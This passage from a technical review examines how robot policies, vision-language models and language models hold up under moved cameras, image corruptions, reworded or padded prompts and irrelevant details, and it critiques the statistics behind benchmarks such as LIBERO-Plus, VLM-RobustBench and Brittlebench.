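The first two rows show that a second camera helps. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm, so its view stays the same when someone moves the camera that overlooks the table. With a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points instead of 78.5. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

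In the object-layout experiments, extra objects on the table made little difference to five of the policies, but those policies succeeded much less often when the target object was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that they had partly memorised where the target usually was. The network that told stars from moons by their place in the picture used a similar shortcut.

High scores on unchanged tasks do not reliably predict how well newer policies handle a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) includes a comparison in which a policy called X-VLA succeeded in 98.1% of unchanged trials but only 23.4% of those with a moved camera, while another, π0.5, succeeded in 96.9% and 75.4%. The same comparison lists π0 twice, with a moved-camera success rate of 13.8% in one entry and 61.0% in a rerun. Because results can differ this much under the same policy name, a buyer would need results for the exact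 version on offer.

### Robustness that comes from ignoring the instruction

Rewording the instruction, one of the milder changes in LIBERO-Plus, lowered the ten policies' scores by 25.3 points on average, and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 15.6. This could mean that the policies interpreted the instruction correctly however it was phrased. To check this, Fei and colleagues ran two further tests.

In the first experiment, they replaced the instruction with an empty one. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a set of tasks that involve handling different objects, and did much worse only on long tasks with several stages. In the second, they kept the scene and changed the target, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup as in the original task.

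Much of the apparent robustness to wording therefore came from ignoring the instruction. A paired test that changes only things that should not matter cannot detect this, because a policy that ignores its instruction will pass. Testers also need cases in which the right action changes. A warehouse robot that picks up the usual item regardless of what was ordered could do well on the first kind of test and still be useless for the job.

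Although the instruction text contributes little to the policy's choice of task, it can still disrupt the movement. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT with several kinds of altered instruction. The policy kept about two-thirds of its normal success rate under most of them, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained competing text.

LIBERO-MOR covers a wider range of faults than LIBERO-Plus. It applies 22 changes, from blurred images to delayed motor commands, at three strengths each. Seven policies succeeded in 79.0% to 97.0% of unchanged trials but only 39.7% to 62.7% of changed ones. Only two of the 22 changes move the camera, one by shaking it and the other by shifting it, so these averages don't measure robustness to camera movement.

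The trial counts also limit what the benchmark can show. Each policy ran 13,200 changed trials but only 200 unchanged ones, five for each of 40 tasks. On unchanged tasks, the policies AVA-VLA and CogACT scored 95.0% and 94.0%, a difference of two trials. On changed tasks, CogACT led by 58.3% to 49.7%, a difference of more than 1,100 trials. Theeight-point gap on changed tasks is much more reliable, although those trials reuse the same 200 combinations of task and starting conditions. Each task has only five trials for a given change at a given strength, too few to distinguish a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 90%.

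### Training for moved cameras

An obvious fix is to train the policy on demonstrations from many camera positions. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this with a version of π0.5 in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They blacked out the wrist camera so that any improvement had to come from better use of the main camera. After training with the camera in one place, the policy succeeded in 91.1% of ordinary trials and 16.8% of trials with a moved camera. Simply training on mixed camera positions raised success with moved cameras to 74.7%, but lowered ordinary success to 78.7%.

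If the camera moves in use resemble those in the test, the mixed training is the better choice only when the camera is out of place more than about 18% of the time. A factory with a firmly bolted camera would do better with the original policy and a check that the camera has not shifted.

Huang and colleagues avoided the loss by training on paired views. They reset the simulator to moments from recorded demonstrations and rendered each moment from both the usual camera position and a different one. The arm and the objects are in the same places in both images, so the correct movement is also the same. Ordinary training on 338,575 of these pairs gave 79.8% success with moved cameras and 93.6% with the usual one.

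They then added a penalty for disagreement between the two views. The policy produces a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in steps, and at each step the network predicts the direction and size of the adjustment, called the velocity. Let v₀ be the prediction from the usual view, v₁ the prediction from the moved view, and u the correct velocity, which comes from the demonstration. Training reduces

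½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

The first part brings both predictions closer to the demonstration, and the second brings them closer to each other. λ controls the strength of the second part, and Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1. With this penalty, success rose to 87.2% with moved cameras and was 94.2% with the usual camera, averaged over three training runs.

In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the penalty worked merely by smoothing the network's output, in which case it would not matter which images were paired. They applied the penalty to the usual camera's view of one moment and a moved camera's view of an unrelated moment. Success fell to 25.8% with moved cameras and 50.8% with the usual one. The mismatched penalty had pushed the network towards making the same movement in different situations.

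Two features of the experiment may make the repair look somewhat better than it is. First, the moved cameras in training and testing came from the same range, so the test positions were no longer unfamiliar. In a separate experiment, the team trained on only part of that range, and the benefit still extended to positions outside that part, most of all for cameras swung sideways around the scene. Second, the simple mixed-camera training and the paired training used different datasets. Every pair includes the usual view, so the recovery in ordinary success may be partly due to the data.

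Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *One View, One Action*, improved robustness by training a network to predict each movement relative to every camera as well as to the robot's base. Most policies learn to express movements relative to the base. A left-to-right movement in the picture may be forwards or sideways for the base, depending on where the camera stands, and the network has to learn this relation. The method requires known camera positions during training, but the simulated training data did not include added moved cameras. On LIBERO-Plus, success was 75.4% with moved cameras, compared with 66.2% for π0.5, and 88.4% with a different starting position for the arm, compared with 67.2%.

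Both teams also tested physical robots, on a much smaller scale. Huang and colleagues used three tabletop tasks, with ten trials for each task and camera placement. With camera placements absent from the training data, their method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%, or from 48 to 67 successes in 90 trials. If the trials were independent, the true improvement could plausibly be from about 7 to 35 percentage points. On three other tasks, with changes in spatial conditions, Liu and colleagues raised success from 28.3% to 58.3%. Success improved in simulation too, but robots that still fail in a quarter or more of trials would need close supervision.

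### Vision-language models and changes of viewpoint

A VLM could provide some of that supervision by judging from a camera image how far a robot has got with its task. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs on this by giving each model key frames from a demonstration and one further picture, then asking it to estimate what percentage of the task was complete. The further picture came either from the same camera as the demonstration or from a different one.

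GPT-5's error score rose from 14.6 with the same camera to 20.5 with a different one, but it ordered the pictures equally well in both cases, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 is a perfect ordering). Changing the camera affected other models more. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, the error score rose from 16.8 to 30.9 and the rank correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.51. Intern3.5-VL-38B wrongly labeled 51.3% of answerable questions unanswerable when the camera differed, up from 0.5% when it was the same. If these two models supervised a robot through a different camera, the Intern model would raise frequent false alarms, and the Qwen model would often misjudge progress without warning.

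*MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, July 2026) includes newer models but measures a different ability. The researchers asked 15 models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families where one object lay relative to another in a rendered scene with labelled axes. For each of the three axes, the models had to say whether the object was in the positive direction, in the negative direction or level with the other, so guessing would get all three right about 3.7% of the time. In the hardest setting, with six views of each scene, accuracy ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

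With only one view, no model reached 34%, partly because a single picture often doesn't show enough to determine the answer. Six views raised the accuracy of the eight newer models by 25.5 points on average. These results measure how well a model combines views, not whether changing the camera angle changes its answer. The errors do show one weakness related to camera angle. The models usually described the two-dimensional layout correctly but misread which way the axes pointed in three dimensions, especially when the axes pointed in unconventional directions. A program that chose the most useful viewpoints, still using at most six images, raised the accuracy of four models by 12.3 to 20.0 points.

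## Experiments that change lighting, image quality and surroundings

Images from a fixed camera can change when daylight fades, fog drifts in, someone puts a patterned cloth on the table, or new software compresses the images before the model receives them. Researchers can simulate many of these changes on a computer and apply them to photographs whose correct answers they already know. This makes it easy to run paired tests, which compare a model's answers on the original and altered versions of the same photograph.

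### Graded damage to the same photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the template for such tests, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, and heavy compression, each at five strengths. They asked developers not to train on these alterations.

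Some alterations make recognition much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each classifier with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For an alteration c, they added up the error rates E at the five strengths s and divided by AlexNet's total:

corruption error(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

On unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, which was 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Over the 15 alterations, its error rate averaged 77% of AlexNet's. The improvement carried over well to changes in brightness (57%) but hardly at all to glass blur (89%), which imitates a view through frosted glass. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how far each network's error rose above its rate on unaltered photographs, the newer networks were no better than AlexNet.

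*LAION-C* (2025) argues that ImageNet-C is now a weaker test of unfamiliar inputs because huge web training collections already include its kinds of distortion. On the paper's six new distortions, the best models matched or beat the best human observers at sorting pictures into 16 broad categories.

Simulated weather also only approximates real weather. ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a cloud pattern over a flat photograph, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The paired test measures the effect of the pattern, but researchers still need to check how well the pattern represents real fog.

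### Wildlife cameras in new places

Biologists study animals with camera traps, which take a picture when they detect heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 of these pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on odd-numbered days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new locations.

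The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping nearly halved the gap, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.5, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

A different mix of animals probably does not explain the drop, since all the cameras were in one region and the overall mix was similar at familiar and new locations. But the comparison is unpaired, and the cameras differed in how they faced the animals and in whether they used infrared light or a white flash. The 22-point drop therefore reflects the whole effect of moving to a new site, which is what a biologist needs to know, rather than the effect of the background alone.

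Even the figure for familiar locations may be optimistic. Beery and colleagues found that splitting the pictures at a single date made the task harder, because vegetation and animals changed with the seasons, so they alternated training and test days instead. A classifier trained this year and used next year would face the harder task.

One remedy is to label some images from the new site. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local pictures. They note that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" in a new region, where both the species and the backgrounds may be unfamiliar.

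Computer graphics let researchers change an image's background while keeping everything else the same. In the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) rendered the same objects in a desert, a forest, a living room and a basement, among other changes. Further training on labelled photographs often made general-purpose image models rely more on the background.

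### How much a model gains from the picture

A VLM can sometimes work out the answer from the wording of the question, and then damage to the picture doesn't lower its score. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured this separately in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, 869 from MMBench, which depends heavily on the pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects. They altered the pictures in 42 ways at three strengths each, and in seven more ways that have no strength, such as turning them upside down, for a total of 133 settings. Their main averages cover nine of the models and leave out two that reason at length before answering.

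Besides the accuracy drop, the researchers calculated how much each model gained from seeing the picture at all:

visual gain = accuracy with the original picture − accuracy with no picture

relative corruption error = (accuracy drop / visual gain) × 100%

At 100%, the model does no better with the altered picture than with none.

This second measure can reverse a comparison. Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, but it removed a smaller share of the pictures' benefit on MMBench (about 17%) than on MMMU-Pro (about 45%). The shares differ because the average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

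The ratio is unreliable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 7.1 points higher with pictures than without them, and strong warping lowered its score by 7.4 points. Saxena and colleagues call this warping "truly adversarial" because the model did worse than with no picture, but the difference is one or two questions out of 532.

### Mild changes that do more damage than strong ones

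Most of the 133 settings did little harm. The nine models lost between about 1.7 and 3.5 points on MMBench on average across all settings, but each lost between 26 and 34 points in the worst setting.

A mild change could reduce accuracy more than a severe one. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by 1.6. The 34-point loss came from resampling, which recalculates a picture's pixels for a different size, in this case a sixfold enlargement. The table gives average accuracy drops on MMBench, in percentage points, for the three Qwen3-VL models in the main comparison.

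| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Darkening | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |

Strong darkening reportedly led to a loss of 4.0 points for three models and an average loss of 1.6 points over all nine. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the other six models lost only about 0.4 points each. Mild glass blur caused a larger loss than either figure.

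Glass blur became less harmful as its setting increased. It smooths the image and jumbles neighbouring pixels, but the three settings differ only in the amount of smoothing, and extra smoothing may hide some of the jumbling. As a more general explanation, Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that moving pixels disturbs the pattern within the small squares that most VLMs work with, while darkening or compression leaves the arrangement intact. They did not test this.

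Three features of the experiment limit these results. First, the researchers chose the "mild" and "strong" settings themselves and did not ask people to rate the pictures, so the study does not directly compare a model's losses with how bad a picture looks to a person. The printed examples do support the contrast, since a picture at a tenth of its brightness looks plainly worse than one with light blur.

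Second, some alterations can change the right answer. Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1, and mirroring them by 6.9, but the answer key stayed the same. If a question asks which side of the plate the cup is on, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, and a model that reads the mirrored picture correctly is marked wrong, so these drops probably overstate brittleness.

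The loss after enlargement probably depends on what the program did next, such as cropping the enlarged picture or shrinking it again, because making a picture bigger does not by itself remove anything from it. The paper specifies little more than the factor of six. The finding is a good reason to test a system's own resizing software, but it is not a basis for predicting how large the loss will be with that software.

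Saxena and colleagues also counted how often a stronger setting did less damage than a weaker one. This happened at least once in 30% of the combinations of model and alteration on MMBench, and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. They attribute these cases to the models rather than chance, because they fixed the random seeds. But fixed seeds don't remove the chance involved in sampling questions, and a single question can reverse the order of two settings. If an alteration had no effect and the scores at the three settings differed only by chance, the scores would break the expected order five times out of six.

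On average, stronger settings did more harm. On MMBench, the alterations removed 1.6% of the visual gain at the mild setting, 4.0% at the medium and 9.7% at the strong. Strength is therefore a reasonable guide to the average loss, but a poor one for comparing glass blur with darkness.

### Why safe limits are hard to set by eye

Suppose a warehouse tells its staff to switch off a picture-checking system whenever they can't see the goods clearly on the monitor. With models like these, staff would switch the system off in dim light, even though it would still answer most questions correctly. They would leave it running behind a slightly frosted cover because they could still recognise everything in the picture, but in that condition one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, changed 10.6% of all its answers from right to wrong.

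Other studies also found that models and people do not always have trouble with the same images. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models do best on certain tasks with images that people consider degraded. In Leinberger's rendered scenes, classifiers did better in dim light than under the coloured lights, although people might expect darkness to be the greater problem.

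A limit for one model may not suit another, either. In VLM-RobustBench, strong shot noise lowered the Gemma model's score by 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the Qwen models. If a supplier replaces the model behind a product, the old limit may no longer be safe, even if the camera and building stay the same.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) measured where accuracy starts to fall for GLM-5.3, a language model to which they had connected a separate image network. It answered 62.9% of 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the pictures and 41.9% without them. Moderate noise, a brightness increase of up to 50%, and even the removal of all colour made no clear difference to accuracy.

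The researchers then tried stronger changes on 180 of the questions. Tripling the brightness did not measurably harm performance, but a sixfold increase lowered it by 11.7 points and a twelvefold increase by 16.7. Noise lowered performance more gradually, by 5.6, 9.4 and then 19.4 points as they raised its level. With so few questions, each estimate is uncertain by roughly five or six points either way.

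Picking the worst results from a small trial tends to exaggerate them, so Lee and colleagues repeated the strongest noise and brightness settings on the other 1,550 questions. The losses were 21.4 points for noise and 17.5 for brightness, slightly larger than in the small trial. The loss from noise was about as large as the model's whole gain from seeing the pictures. An operator could use a series like this to choose a brightness limit for this model, but it covers only two kinds of severe change and omits glass blur and resampling, which caused the unexpected damage in VLM-RobustBench.

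### Difficult scenes for robots

Robots also encounter glass, glare and clutter, which a filter applied to the whole picture cannot imitate. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,183 questions about such scenes and groups the difficulties by four physical factors. Material covers transparent, shiny or heavily patterned surfaces. Viewpoint includes odd angles and objects partly outside the picture. Lighting covers scenes or areas that are too bright or too dark, and geometry includes clutter, stacked objects and objects that hide one another.

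The researchers asked AI image editors to add one difficulty to an ordinary picture, such as a bright glare on a surface, a crumpled cloth on the table, or clutter around the object the question was about. Annotators checked that each question still made sense and corrected the answer where necessary. Accuracy fell from 64.3% on the original pictures to 40.1% on the edited ones for the Qwen3.6 models, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5, and from 51.0% to 35.5% for Qwen3-VL.

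Part of these drops may come from the editing. An image editor redraws the picture and may leave faint traces or unintentionally alter small details. The comparison has no control for this, such as testing the models on pictures that the editor redrew without adding a difficulty. Still, a drop of 24 points is probably too large for small editing errors to explain in full.

Scores for two other model families hardly changed. InternVL3.5 fell from 10.0% to 9.9% and Molmo2 from 12.2% to 11.5%. Their scores on ordinary pictures were already too low to fall much.

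The models' low scores are probably due partly to strict scoring. About 61% of the benchmark's questions ask the model to locate an object or a place to put one. In the main results, an answer given as a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 95% of the area the two boxes cover together. That may be stricter than a robot arm needs to pick up a cup, and InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 met the standard at most 0.5% of the time.

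The strict rule also affects the comparison with commercial models. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, while the best open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1%. GPT-5.5's boxes met the 95% standard 15.0% of the time and a looser 50% standard 80.3% of the time, and the latter rate is close to that of the best open models.

A limit on answer length may also have lowered the commercial models' scores. Wu and colleagues allowed every model 64 tokens, which is enough for a letter or a few coordinates. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 can reason at length before they answer, and if that reasoning counts towards the limit, they may run out of tokens before reaching an answer. It is unclear from the scores whether this happened. GPT-5.5 scored highest of all 16 models on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations (80.3%), which would be surprising if the limit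 had cut off many of its answers, but it scored lowest on questions about the state of an object (38.9%). The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the open models see better in difficult scenes, and the paired results do not include the commercial models.

### Repairing the picture first

If glare or darkness causes a model's errors, correcting the image before the model answers might help. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B identify the main difficulty in each picture. They then used an image editor to try to correct it, for example by brightening a dark scene or enlarging a small object. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0% when the model answered using both the original and the edited picture, and to 48.9% when it used only the edited one.

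That 5.8-point gain is modest for the effort. The next larger model in the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 49.7% on the original pictures. The researchers used about 150 hours of processor time to edit the pictures they repaired, whereas running all the open models on the benchmark took about 48.

The gain may also be smaller in a real building. Qwen-Image-Edit, which made the repairs, was one of the two editors that had created the artificial difficulties, and it may be better at undoing its own changes than at removing real glare. Separate results for natural and edited pictures would show whether this matters. Repairs also raise a safety concern, because an editor fills in details that are missing from the picture. Wu and colleagues found cases in which a repair changed a relevant detail and turned a right answer into a wrong one. A robot that acts on a repaired picture could reach for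 an edge that the editor added.

### Real photographs and generated images

Newer models still have trouble with some real photographs. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 54 visual tasks, such as outlining cells, marking shadows and working out the floor plan of a room. The model looks at the picture and writes a program that draws the answer. The program then runs without access to the picture, so it cannot use ready-made image software to find the edges.

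All ten models scored lower on the 14 tasks with real images than on the 40 with computer-generated ones. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest overall score, averaged 40.8 out of 100 on the real images and 73.8 on the generated ones. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 25.4 and 72.4.

The real and generated images were used for different tasks, so these large gaps may not reflect drops in accuracy. The real images include tissue under a microscope, scanned documents and circuit boards, while many of the generated ones show invented rooms and objects. Outlining glands in tissue may be harder than finding a shadow in a simple scene, whether the picture is real or not. Scores also varied widely among the real images. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.3 for marking the parts of a document page and 65.0 for outlining glands. So an average over 14 tasks depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, and most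 tasks had only one test picture.

How the researchers prepared the images adds to the problem. They adjusted the difficulty of the generated scenes until another model, Kimi K3, scored between about 25 and 65, but chose the real images without using any model's score. For 13 of the generated tasks, they also threw out scenes that conventional image-processing software could solve too well. This probably helps explain why such software showed the opposite pattern, scoring 24.3 on real images and 13.5 on generated ones.

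Tang and colleagues therefore describe the gap as "descriptive rather than causal". A paired test would use the same task with a photograph of a room and a rendering of it that has the same furniture, camera position and lighting.

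## Experiments that change the wording, format or length of text

Text is easier to alter than a photograph. A researcher can swap two letters, rephrase a sentence or paste in an unrelated page, then give a language model both the original and the altered question. It is harder to make sure that both versions have the same right answer.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Their program leaves equations alone when it adds typing errors. A language model checked the four riskiest kinds of change and found five failures to preserve meaning in 2,400 questions. A change can fail, for example, when the program breaks up a phrase like "greater than" or deletes an "of" that links two quantities. Even if all five failures had come from one kind of change, they would explain less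 than one percentage point of the drop in accuracy that change caused.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether rewording a question changes what a model would deal with first. In one example, rain starts to fall on a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Two judges checked each paraphrase, and any that either judge objected to were excluded. On the remaining 262 prompts, rewording made no statistically reliable difference to the priorities of four models.

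By default, Romanou and colleagues' benchmark, Brittlebench, adds typing errors to about half of all words, far more than most people would leave in a message. A question altered this way can keep its meaning but become hard to read. No people took the altered exams, so it is unknown how much better a careful reader would have done than the models.

### Exam questions with damaged text

Brittlebench changes prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. Word-level changes add typing errors, delete common short words, merge or split words, or insert extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context gives the model a role to play, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

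Romanou and colleagues applied these changes to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice exams: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval (writing computer code) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). They tested two commercial models and six open ones. The table covers six of these eight models. For each group of changes, it shows the largest drop, in percentage points, that any single change caused in a model's average score on the six exams.

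| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of the word-level changes, runs of extra spaces lowered Claude's score most, by 6.5 points, compared with 4.3 for typing errors. People can introduce such spaces without noticing when they copy text from a PDF. Typing errors lowered GPT-5's score most. These figures come from only six exams, so they are too rough to rank the two models. Resampling the exams gave plausible ranges of 4 to 10 points for Claude and 4 to 17 for GPT-5.

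GPT-5's losses are also oddly uniform, with ten of the 15 changes each lowering its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. One of the ten was putting spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. Such similar losses from such different changes may come from how the test was run, and repeated runs would help to check this.

Paraphrases hardly affected the other seven models. But Romanou and colleagues note that a language model's rewording may make a question easier by standardising its language, so people's own rewordings could lower scores more. Other recent evidence also suggests that rewording matters less than it did. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five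 leading models gave consistent moral judgments across paraphrases at rates between 0.90 and 1.00, so at the lowest rate one judgment in ten could still depend on the phrasing.

Small changes also affect comparisons between models. A single change reordered the models in 63% of cases, but this figure covers only the six open models, and some of the reorderings may be swaps between two models with nearly equal scores. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.82 for typing errors and 0.67 for added quotation marks, so formatting disturbed the order more than spelling did. Anyone choosing between models would do well to test them with the exact prompt format their own software produces.

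### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Some of the losses may come from answers that the scoring program could not read. The models could reason before answering, but the program accepts only an answer letter inside a required tag. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below random guessing. The model was probably often failing to put a letter inside the tag.

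Claude's results suggest the same. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out questions whose answers the program could not read. Typing errors, deleted words and runs of spaces then lowered Claude's score by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 for the same three changes in the main results. The two analyses weight the exams differently, which may explain part of the difference. A person reading the reply might not care where the letter is, but software that depends on the tag would fail.

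On the programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models tended to copy the altered words into their code, so a variable called "number" became "numbe r" and the program would not run. The failure is severe, but it is doubtful that this kind of change preserves meaning, because a space inside a variable name matters in code.

### Separating wording from difficulty

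Romanou and colleagues' brittleness measure, the share of variance that comes from wording rather than difficulty, is simple to calculate. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first part reflects the difficulty of the questions and the second reflects their wording, since p(1 − p) is zero for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

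Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings, and gets 4, 4, 2 and 0 of the wordings right. The values of p, the share of wordings answered correctly, are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and their average is 0.625. Their variance is (0.375² + 0.375² + 0.125² + 0.625²)/4, or 0.172. The second part is the average of p(1 − p). Only the third question contributes to it, so it is 0.25/4, or 0.063. The total variance is 0.234, and wording accounts for 27% of it.

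In Brittlebench, this share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But it depends heavily on the questions. If the examiner drops the fourth question, which the model always gets wrong, the share rises from 27% to 60%, although no answer has changed. Harsher changes to the text would also raise it. The share is therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions and changes, but poor for comparing different exams.

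The share is also an upper limit because each version ran only once. It does not count cases where a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

### Irrelevant details in arithmetic problems

A user may mention facts that have nothing to do with the question. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such facts in *GSM-Symbolic* by adding them to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

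Adding a sentence like this lowered the score of every model tested, in one case by more than 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra sentence did not generally restore its accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

Another test replaced the names and numbers in 100 problems to make 50 new versions of each. The new numbers change the right answer but not the method. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this test with 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for that, the change remained significant in four of the eight.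 With only 100 original problems, though, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may not be fully robust either.

The result for irrelevant sentences has held up better. Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt that test with controls in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They added either a distracting sentence or a neutral one, and matched the lengths of the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of two models solved when reasoning step by step.

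| Added sentence | Llama 3.3-70B (%) | Gemma 2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, without a number | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, with a number | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distracting, with the same number | 78.0 | 55.6 |

About one point of Llama's 17-point drop comes from the extra text, four from the presence of a number, and 12 from the suggestion that the number matters. The test deliberately uses difficult cases. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three sentences for each problem, and the researchers picked one plausible enough to distract. A user's ordinary asides would probably cause a smaller drop.

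The same Llama model solved only 53.8% of the unaltered GSM8K problems in Brittlebench, but 65.6% with added context in the prompt. It solved 95% of very similar problems in Qu and Gomes's tests, so the Brittlebench set-up probably greatly understated its ability. Its gains and losses in Brittlebench may depend more on the form of the answer than on arithmetic.

Qu and Gomes also traced the error inside the network by copying internal values from a run on one version of a problem into a run on another, layer by layer, and checking how the answer changed. The distracting sentence caused the error in the middle layers, which select the operations to perform, and not in the later layers, which carry them out. A small set of components in the middle layers counteracted the wrong selection, and strengthening them recovered about half of the failures without retraining. This fits the kiwi example,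 where the models added and subtracted correctly but included a step that did not belong. It is also evidence against the idea that these models have no orderly method.

Making models ignore every odd detail would be a poor fix, because some of those details matter. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) includes problems with a real-world complication, some of which have no sensible answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave acceptable answers to 51% of them and GPT-5 to 80%. Together, the five models in the study declined to solve nonsensical problems only about a third of the time. A model that ignored anything unusual would pass the kiwi test but fail this one. Similarly, some robots pass tests with reworded instructions because they ignore the instructions.

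### Longer inputs and unrelated material

Software often gives a language model far more text than a question needs, such as search results, earlier messages or whole documents. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on problems that required combining four rules, with irrelevant rules added to the prompt. Most models did well with 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no errors with 128. But the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules.

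*GraphNIAH* (2026) used much longer inputs, with questions about networks of real-world connections. As the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant. But an 11-point loss would matter to a user, so Gemini's result is better read as inconclusive than as proof of stability. Even the shortest input was as long as a large book, so the test cannot measure how much worse a model does on long inputs than on short ones.

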